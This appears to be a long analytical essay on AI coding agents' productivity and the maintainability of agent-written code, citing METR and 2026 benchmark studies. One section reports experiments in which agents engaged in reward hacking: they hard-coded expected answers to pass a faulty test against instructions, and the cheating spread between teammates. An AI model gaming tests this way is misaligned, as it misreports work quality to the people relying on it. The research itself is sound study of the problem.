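METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI influenced the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, each researcher would have to produce about 2.6 times as much to achieve this, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Starting from the lower figure of 1.4 instead gives about 1.7 times as much per researcher. Either way, Anthropic seems to have turned some of its extra code into results, though far less than the eightfold rise in code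 would suggest. Unlike Chen and Stratton, METR had no similar company without AI for comparison.

An AI laboratory is also an unusually favourable place for coding agents. A computer can score a new model on benchmarks more easily than anyone can score an invoice feature. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. Much research code is probably needed for only a few experiments, so its maintainability matters less. Anthropic's staff can also use models that other firms can't yet buy. But the laboratory still has bottlenecks, including human code review.

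Estimates also differ on how well AI's work can substitute for people's. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at only 0.25 for developers on GitHub. Kwa considers any elasticity below 0.5 implausible for code and other research work at Anthropic. At 0.25, his equations would imply that agents had made coding about 270 times as fast and that researchers spent less than 2% of their time on it. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests extra code is worth more at Anthropic than in most software projects.

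The age of the code may also matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was only 12%, which could be due to chance. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so most of its code must be fairly new. A company that has sold the same accounting software for 15 years would have much more old code, and might gain little from agents until they get better at working with it.

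## Why might fast output produce software that is hard to maintain?

The maintainability objection is about what agent-written code will be like to work on in a few years. Its first claim is that most of software's cost comes after release. Changing software safely requires someone to understand it, but agents write code faster than people can learn how it works. Tests don't solve this problem, because they check what a program does now, not how easily anyone can change it. If all of this is right, a company that builds quickly with agents saves time at first but loses it later in maintenance. People who expect agents to replace most developers have a reply to each of these claims.

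### The cost after release

In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Ewerlöf (2026) accepts that AI has made code much cheaper to create, but argues that most of the cost of running software at scale comes from maintenance, reliability, security and coping with growth. Ewerlöf gives no figures for this. In Sonar's survey, developers spent less of their week on maintenance than on coding, though part of that coding was also work on existing programs.

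Software needs upkeep even though it doesn't wear out. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, argues that all successful software gets changed, because users who like a program try it on cases its developers never planned for, and because the program outlives the machines it first ran on. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied more than twenty releases of OS/360, an operating system for IBM mainframes. Under their law of continuing change, a system in use keeps changing until its owners judge it cheaper to freeze and rebuild it.

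Suppose the accounting-software company can build its euro invoices in two ways. A careful version takes 10 days to build and 2 days a year to maintain. A quick version, which an agent writes with little thought about design, takes 2 days to build and 4 days a year to maintain. These numbers are invented and count only people's working days.

| Years after release | Careful version, total days | Quick version, total days |
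|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 22 | 26 |
| 10 | 30 | 42 |

The quick version takes less total work for the first four years and more after that, because it saves 8 days of building but needs 2 extra days of upkeep each year.

This example assumes that upkeep stays constant, which probably favours the quick version. Belady and Lehman's second law, the law of increasing entropy, holds that a system becomes less structured as people change it unless they work to prevent this. If the quick version's upkeep rose by half a day every year while the careful version's stayed at 2 days, the quick version would overtake the careful one in total work early in the fourth year.

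Upkeep also affects how many developers a company needs. In a year of 200 working days, a developer could build 20 features carefully, and these would need 40 days of upkeep the next year. The same developer could build 100 features quickly, but those would need 400 days of upkeep a year, the full-time work of two people.

A lot of software is not used long enough to reach a fourth year. Ewerlöf lists several kinds of program whose code nobody strictly needs to read, including personal tools, proofs of concept and throwaway scripts. A failure in one of these does little harm. In fields such as healthcare, aviation and finance, a mistake can lose money or kill people, and Ewerlöf thinks a person has to understand the code well enough to take responsibility for it.

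The first reply to the objection is that agents will also do the upkeep. If they cut the human time spent on upkeep by three quarters, the careful version needs half a day a year and the quick version needs one day. The quick version then takes less total human time for the first 16 years, which may be longer than the company keeps the feature.

But agents may help more with the careful version. An agent, like a person, can attend to only so much code at once, so *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* argues that clear boundaries between the parts of a program help agents for the same reason they help people. Suppose agents cut upkeep from 2 days to half a day for the careful version, but only from 4 days to 3 for the quick one. The break-even time is then 3.2 years, which is shorter than if agents did no upkeep. This reply therefore depends on how well agents can extend code that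 other agents wrote in a hurry, which researchers have begun to test.

### Understanding the code before changing it

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the best-known account of why maintaining software depends on understanding it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programming mainly produces a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the code is secondary. He takes this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom it means the knowledge that lets a person do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world, why it is written that way, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

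Naur's main example is a compiler. The group that wrote it helped a second group extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had all the code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. But in several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure, and overlooked facilities that the documents described at length. The original programmers spotted these cases at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

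Naur also describes a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code. Customers' programmers had full documentation and guidance but regularly ran into problems that the experienced group could easily solve.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought it strictly impossible to recover the theory from documents alone.

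An agent that starts a new session on an old codebase is in a similar position to the second compiler group, except that it may have nobody to ask. If agents wrote the code and no person ever read it, there may never have been a team with a theory of the program, in which case the program would already be dead by Naur's definition when it was released.

Naur's cases are more convincing than his argument that only people can hold a theory. He reasons that nobody can write down rules for seeing which part of a program resembles a new demand, any more than for recognising faces or tunes. But computers now recognise faces and tunes by learning from examples. So his argument suggests that documents cannot contain a whole theory, but not that a machine cannot have one. An agent that traces a fault through a large codebase and explains it correctly has at least part of the theory Naur describes.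 But it may have to rebuild this knowledge in every session from the code and notes, which may not explain why the company chose the invoice-date exchange rate.

### Regenerating code instead of changing it

A company could avoid understanding old code by having agents rewrite the program from its specification. Naur gave similar advice for dead programs. He recommended discarding the code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought was more likely to succeed than reviving the program and no more expensive. Under the law of continuing change, a system's owners also eventually recreate it once that becomes cheaper, and agents have made rewriting much cheaper.

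*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* argues that code will become a throwaway by-product, like the machine instructions a compiler produces, and that companies will keep the specification instead. A company could then regenerate all its code whenever a new security requirement or a better algorithm appeared. This is safe only if every program that satisfies the specification is acceptable. The essay gives the example of a government that hires one contractor to write a specification and a bitter rival to write any program that meets it. The first contractor has to assume that the rival will read every sentence as uncharitably as possible. The essay argues that English is too ambiguous for this and proposes writing specifications in formal languages, with mathematical proofs that each new program meets them.

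Suppose accounting software that customers have used for 15 years is regenerated from a specification that requires it to add 8.25% sales tax. The old program calculates the tax on each item and rounds it to the nearest cent, but nobody wrote this down. On three $10 items, the tax is 82.5 cents each, which rounds to 83 cents, so the invoice shows $2.49 in tax. The regenerated program might add up the items first and round the tax once, which gives $2.48. Both programs meet the specification, so either could be proved correct against it. But customers have already paid the old totals and reported them to the tax office. If the new program recalculates past invoices, their books will no longer match those amounts.

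*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* explains this kind of problem with Hyrum's Law, the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. A customer's script may read the fourth column of an exported file as the total. If the new program moves that column, the script may fail or, worse, read the wrong number without anyone noticing.

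Stored data is harder still, because agents can't regenerate it. The customers' records come from every earlier version of the program and may include two years of refunds calculated at the wrong exchange rate. A specification of what the program should do today might not mention any of this, but the new program has to read those records correctly. If it converts them wrongly and customers keep working for a week before anyone notices, the company can't go back to the old program without losing or re-entering that week's work.

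The company could run the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference. The Bun rewrite had a similar safeguard and still introduced 19 regressions. The company would also have to keep the old program, since its code is the fullest record of what customers depend on.

Checking the regenerated code also takes people's time. Suppose the company regenerates the euro feature once a year, and each regeneration takes 2 days, the same as the original build. That equals the careful version's yearly upkeep. If checking takes another 2 days each time, regeneration takes 4 days a year, and the careful version again takes less total time after four years.

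Regeneration therefore looks most promising for parts of a program that do a narrow, precisely defined job and store no data, such as sorting a list of invoices. *Laws of Program Evolution*, a set of university course notes on Lehman and Belady's work, contrasts such programs with "E-type" programs, which are ill-defined and must fit a changing environment. Most of an accounting system is E-type, because tax law and customers' needs keep changing.

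### When code grows faster than understanding

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as awkward programming languages or slow machines. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself and remain whatever language a programmer uses. Brooks calculated that removing every accidental difficulty would bring a tenfold gain only if those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of all effort, which he doubted. He thought AI would make little difference because the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

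Part of this argument is out of date, since agents now help with design and testing, which Brooks counted as essential work. But they don't make the problem itself any simpler, and more code usually means more complexity. Brooks observed that complexity grows much faster than size, because the parts of a program interact. Ten parts can interact in 45 different pairs, while a hundred parts can interact in 4,950, or 110 times as many. Good design prevents most of these interactions, but careless additions allow more of them.

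In Belady and Lehman's data on OS/360, the releases that added the most modules (separate pieces of the program) ran into problems. Most releases added no more than about 400 modules, but three added more. After the first of these, the team needed an unplanned release just to clean up. The other two brought serious delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them the operating system split into at least two independent systems.

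Changes also spread further through OS/360 as it aged. According to Belady and Lehman's fitted curve, developers had to work on about 14% of the modules in the earliest releases and about two-thirds by the twenty-first. When the team worked faster, it had to touch even more of the system. Belady and Lehman suggest that pressure led to more errors, and that developers tended to remove a fault's symptoms rather than its cause.

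This is a small sample from one system built by people rather than AI agents, and Belady and Lehman warn that the link with speed is not statistically conclusive. Lehman later argued that a team has to keep its mastery of a system as the system grows, and warned that "excessive growth diminishes that mastery" (*Lehman's laws of software evolution*). Agents can read code much faster than people, so they may be able to master a system that grows much faster, but the person directing them still reads at human speed. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* argues that nobody can meaningfully maintain a codebase that gains 30,000 lines of dense AI code a day. A developer who can read and understand 500 lines an hour would need 60 hours to get through one day's output.

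Strict design rules can slow the decay. The law of increasing entropy applies only when nobody works to keep a system in order, and agents can do some of that work, as they do at OpenAI. A program can check that the invoice code never changes bank records directly, or that no function is longer than 50 lines. But somebody still has to choose and revise the rules, because a program can't easily check whether a design will suit next year's customers.

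A more ambitious reply is that better models will write code so good that people no longer need to understand it, just as hardly anyone reads what a compiler produces. Nothing in Naur, Brooks or Lehman rules this out, and models have improved quickly. But an agent, unlike a compiler, has to fill in whatever a request leaves out. Maintainability is also hard to grade in training, as Erdil and colleagues noted, so models could get much better at producing working code without improving as much at design.

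### What passing tests leave open

Belady and Lehman point out that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. Brooks adds that even a mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Naur explains why code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain. A programmer can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, but some extend the program's design while others are patches that damage it.

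Tests can also be weaker than they look, even for short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) re-examined programs that researchers had used to study AI reviewers. For one group of programs, the published code defined checks but never ran them. Farrag ran all the programs against the strongest public tests and later found defects in 79 that had passed.

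Stricter tests would catch some of these faults, and agents can easily write thousands of them. But the number of tests matters less than the source of their expected answers. If nobody has noticed that the old accounting program rounds the tax on each item, ten thousand tests based on the specification could still miss that behavior.

### Can agents review agents' code?

Code review can catch problems that tests miss. If agents did the reviewing, people would not have to keep up with the volume of code. Agents already review code in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed more than half of the rest. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment.

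AI reviewers still miss many defects in real projects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. A model had first removed defects it judged impossible to detect from the code. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments could therefore badly overestimate how many defects it catches. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what to merge.

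Farrag's results were much better. Six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, checked whether short Python and Java programs met written requirements. They missed only about 1% of the buggy programs. They wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, or 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and suggest a fix. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests, but some of their changes to correct programs broke those programs.

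Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the kind of code also matters. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured the F1 scores of five models. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of reports that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples but 0.066 on real pull requests. It was also 15 times lower for large changes than for small ones, which is a problem if agents submit large changes. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that AI reviewers also miss many defects when the evidence emerges over several rounds of discussion and revision.

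AI reviewers may also lack information that isn't in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs every time, including a mistake in the rule for leap years. For bugs that required knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates, and in all five runs the AI reviewer commented on a different issue and declared the code correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are rough.

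Adding reviewers helps if they miss different errors. If three reviewers each independently found a third of the errors, together they would find about 70%. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of which were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

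Reviewers can also share a mistaken belief. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes ten AI reviewers that all agreed there was a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. If each reviewer had independently had a 30% chance of making this mistake, all ten would have made it only about six times in a million. Agents often don't even get a second opinion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them it was reviewing its own work.

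AI review may also leave developers knowing less about their codebase. Developers learn how code works by reviewing each other's changes, which helps a team share what Naur calls the program's theory. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and passed on knowledge. The code also grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted AI reviewers' suggestions than when they adopted people's.

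### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also learn from the code around them, so a bad change can do harm even if a reviewer catches it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. Those that instead wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected were cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

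When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the team's shared record, where other agents could see how to pass the faulty test. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat. Something similar could happen in a codebase. An agent might make the test for a 100-euro invoice pass by writing the expected answer into the code, and later agents might copy the trick.

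Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test and the cheat had no label, 20% of the agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this. Many companies already keep rejected changes out of the main codebase, so rejected cheats may spread less there than in the experiment.

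These experiments were harsher than ordinary work because no agent could pass all the tests honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Cheating also varied by model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which is some evidence that better models will behave better. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore has to test the particular models it uses, and test them in teams, since an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat often after seeing another agent do it.

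## Is agent-written code good enough to merge and to build on?

One reply to the maintainability objection is that agents will do the upkeep themselves. For that to work, maintainers must be willing to merge the agents' code, and whoever makes the next change must be able to build on it. Researchers have tested both, although in most experiments an agent rather than a person makes the next change.

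### Would a maintainer accept it?

In March 2026, METR compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the code as it stood before someone fixed the problem, and it succeeds if its change passes tests based on the real fix. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and decided whether to accept each one or request changes. Nearly all of the pull requests had passed the tests.

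Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them who had written which changes. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (35 points without it), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

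Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else or did not really fix the problem. For the euro invoices, an agent might write its own rounding function when the codebase already has one. The tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably ask the agent to use the existing function. Few of the rejections seem to have been quibbles, since the gap was about the same when METR counted every change that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

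The agents had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after reading the maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. But when a first draft is rejected, a developer still has to review the next one, and the attention this takes limits how many agents one person can direct.

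METR's other choices probably helped the agents. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the problems were small, since the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. But the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, so the results describe agents that are more than a year old. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and more whose only fault was quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The study is therefore weak evidence that quality is improving more slowly than correctness.

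### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The benchmark that METR used is no longer a good measure of the best models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training and could remember the fixes, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Once the best models solve most of the problems, these faults can affect scores more than real differences in ability do.

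Overly strict tests would make METR's gap smaller by lowering the test scores, so they don't explain it. METR also had its maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid fix.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor with larger tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

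### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, from June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They kept the instructions about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so that an agent has to use the codebase to work out some of what the maintainer wants. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agent works alone, so here too it gets no comments from a reviewer.

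The grader runs tests to check that the change works, and other commands to check that the program still builds and follows the project's style rules. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the fix can't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. An AI model judges the change against the maintainer's written criteria. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, another AI model adapts the tests to it.

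Maintainers mark a criterion as a "blocker" if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

One task shows a problem that such a grader can catch but ordinary tests can't. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker, so the change scored zero.

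Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, has harder tasks than version 1.1. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent told about a bug in one part of the program should also fix the same bug in a similar part. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

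Fable 5.2's average score of 49.1% is the share of its changes that cleared every blocker, multiplied by the average score of those changes, so it isn't the share that maintainers would merge. If the changes that cleared the blockers scored 80% on average, then about 61% of all the changes cleared them. No change can score more than 100%, so the share must be at least 49.1%. Cognition chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the share is probably higher on ordinary work, but it can't be calculated from this score.

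The higher standard lowered some models' scores much more than others. Opus 5.5 lost about 9 points, scoring 54.6% on version 1.1, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Models that score similarly on an easier benchmark may therefore differ a lot in how much review their work needs. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent, but its model SWE-2 scored only 23.9%, so the benchmark doesn't seem to favour the company. Lu and colleagues said in June that they did not plan to publish the tasks. Withholding the tasks keeps them out of training data but also stops outsiders from checking them.

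### The same task on human and agent code

A maintainer who accepts a change expects it not to cause trouble later. If a later task does go badly, the cause may be the earlier code or the difficulty of the task itself. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method called CodeThread, in which an agent does the same later task on human code and on agent code.

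The researchers start with a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a bug in a function that people wrote. They delete the body of the function, leaving its name and inputs, and ask an agent to rewrite it. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the original passed and still fails the tests for the bug. This gives them two versions of the program that behave alike in every test, one with the human code and one with the agent's. The same AI model then tries to fix the bug in each version. Because the task, model and tests are the same, a consistent difference in the results should come from who wrote the function.

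Patel and colleagues applied this method to 1,377 problems from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It includes only problems for which all four models produced a usable first version.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
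|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three, and the same in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Several of these figures are uncertain because each agent tried each task only once. FeatBench had only 16 shared problems, so Claude's gain there comes from one problem and GPT-5's drop from two.

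The overall pattern is more convincing. Across all the models and benchmarks, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases. In 64% of these, it succeeded on the human version, whereas chance alone would tend to produce an even split. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs, 6 for adding features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

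Patel and colleagues then looked for properties of the code that could explain the gap. They measured each version's length and complexity, including how many paths a program can take through a function and how deeply its conditions nest. None of these standard measures predicted which version the agent would succeed on. The clearest sign of trouble in the agent's version was a change in how it handled bad input or errors. When such a change was present, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

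Suppose the accounting program's original function stops with an error if the exchange rate is missing, while the agent's version returns zero. Both pass the tests, because no test leaves out the rate. A developer then adds a refund feature that relies on the error to catch missing rates. With the agent's version, the program records a refund of zero when the rate is missing. Measuring the code's length or complexity would not reveal this difference.

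Such differences explain only part of the gap. An AI judge examined failures on agent code that had changed how input or errors were handled, and it traced only about a fifth of them to that change. The tests may also account for part of the gap. The largest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found that some tests check for details missing from the instructions. The original human code may already contain some of those details, so an agent building on it would not have to guess them. That would make human code look easier to change than it is.

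### Broken behaviour or poor structure?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes in their original order. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once on code that contains the developers' earlier changes and once on code that contains its own. Pan and colleagues first checked that the developers' changes, applied in order, pass all the tests except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails in an agent's version, the agent is therefore responsible.

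The study tested five agent systems, including Claude Code, with two models each, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than when they did not, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance is unlikely to explain the loss, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

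The loss was much larger under a stricter standard, which requires the new change to work and all earlier tests to pass. Agents met this standard on 33.6% of the later tasks when they built on the developers' changes, but on 19.6% when they built on their own changes, a loss of 14.0 percentage points. None of the ten combinations got all three changes right in more than 24% of the episodes.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues separated the cases by whether the agent's own previous code still passed the earlier tests. The table shows the change in success compared with building on the developers' code.

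| Code the agent inherited from itself | Later tasks | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already done | 619 | −1.1 (not significant) | +2.7 (not significant) |

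Two-thirds of the inherited versions already failed earlier tests, and the agents rarely repaired them. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began this way ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. Most of the measured disadvantage of building on agent-written code therefore comes from broken behaviour rather than from poor structure in working code.

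In one case, an agent's mistake spread from one task to the next. The agent had to make a program read a list of changes from text. Its code dropped the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines, so it failed the tests. When the agent built on that code in the next task, it copied the mistake into another part of the program. But it solved the next task when it started from the developers' correct code.

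This result is encouraging for people who expect agents to maintain code, because companies can detect broken behaviour more easily than poor structure. The 14-point loss probably overstates the problem for a company with good tests, because Pan and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, whereas a company's agents can usually run the whole test suite and fix what they break. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had also produced no valid change for the previous task, so it began the next one without a feature that a real team would have noticed was missing. Missing features don't explain the whole loss, though, since agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

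The finding that structure made no difference is less certain than it looks. For solving the new task alone, the confidence interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. A disadvantage of almost 4 points is therefore possible, which is close to CodeThread's average drop of about 4 points for bug fixes. Under the stricter standard, the interval runs from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better, which leaves room for only a tiny disadvantage.

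This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In CodeThread, agents did somewhat worse on agent-written code even though all of it had passed its existing tests. The later task in CodeThread usually affects the code the agent has just rewritten, while more than a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain had nothing to do with the earlier ones. The best explanation Patel and colleagues found in the code was also behavioural, since agents had changed how functions handled errors in ways that no test checked. Both studies suggest that the usual measures of structure poorly predict whether an agent will succeed at the next change.

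Structure may matter more over a longer period than SWE-Maintain covers. Its changes are small, with a median of 17 lines, and half of its projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python. Three changes are also very few for software that a company may keep for 15 years.

Even so, in one episode an agent built up technical debt while its code was passing the tests. The agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks some names that the old code used. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent rewrote only the lines that the task required. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on the shared definitions. When the agent worked on the third task, 8 of the 10 tests failed because the names did not exist.

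Pan and colleagues advise companies to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. The advice to keep tests passing is well supported, but a three-step experiment cannot justify forgoing the review, as their own scheduling example shows.

In the earlier example of the two euro-invoice features, the quick version stayed ahead for 16 years if agents helped equally with the upkeep of both, but for only 3.2 years if they helped much less with the quick one. The SWE-Maintain results fit the 16-year figure better, provided that the quick version passes its tests and that the results for three changes also hold for thirty.

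### Longer series of changes

Two other benchmarks follow agents for longer, though neither compares the same later task on human and agent code. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it in several steps without knowing what would come next. One program, a tool for searching source code, handles only Python files at first and later has to handle five more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it.

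The benchmark has 36 such programs and 196 steps. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed a whole program without a failure. This standard is strict because one early mistake can cause a failure at every later step. Without the tests from earlier steps, the best result was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. They call one of their measures "structural erosion", which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function a mass:

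mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Here complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 5 × √16, or 20, for a total of 200. The program also has one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. Its mass is 20 × √100, or 200, so the program's erosion is 50%. If an agent supports each new currency by adding conditions to the large function, erosion rises.

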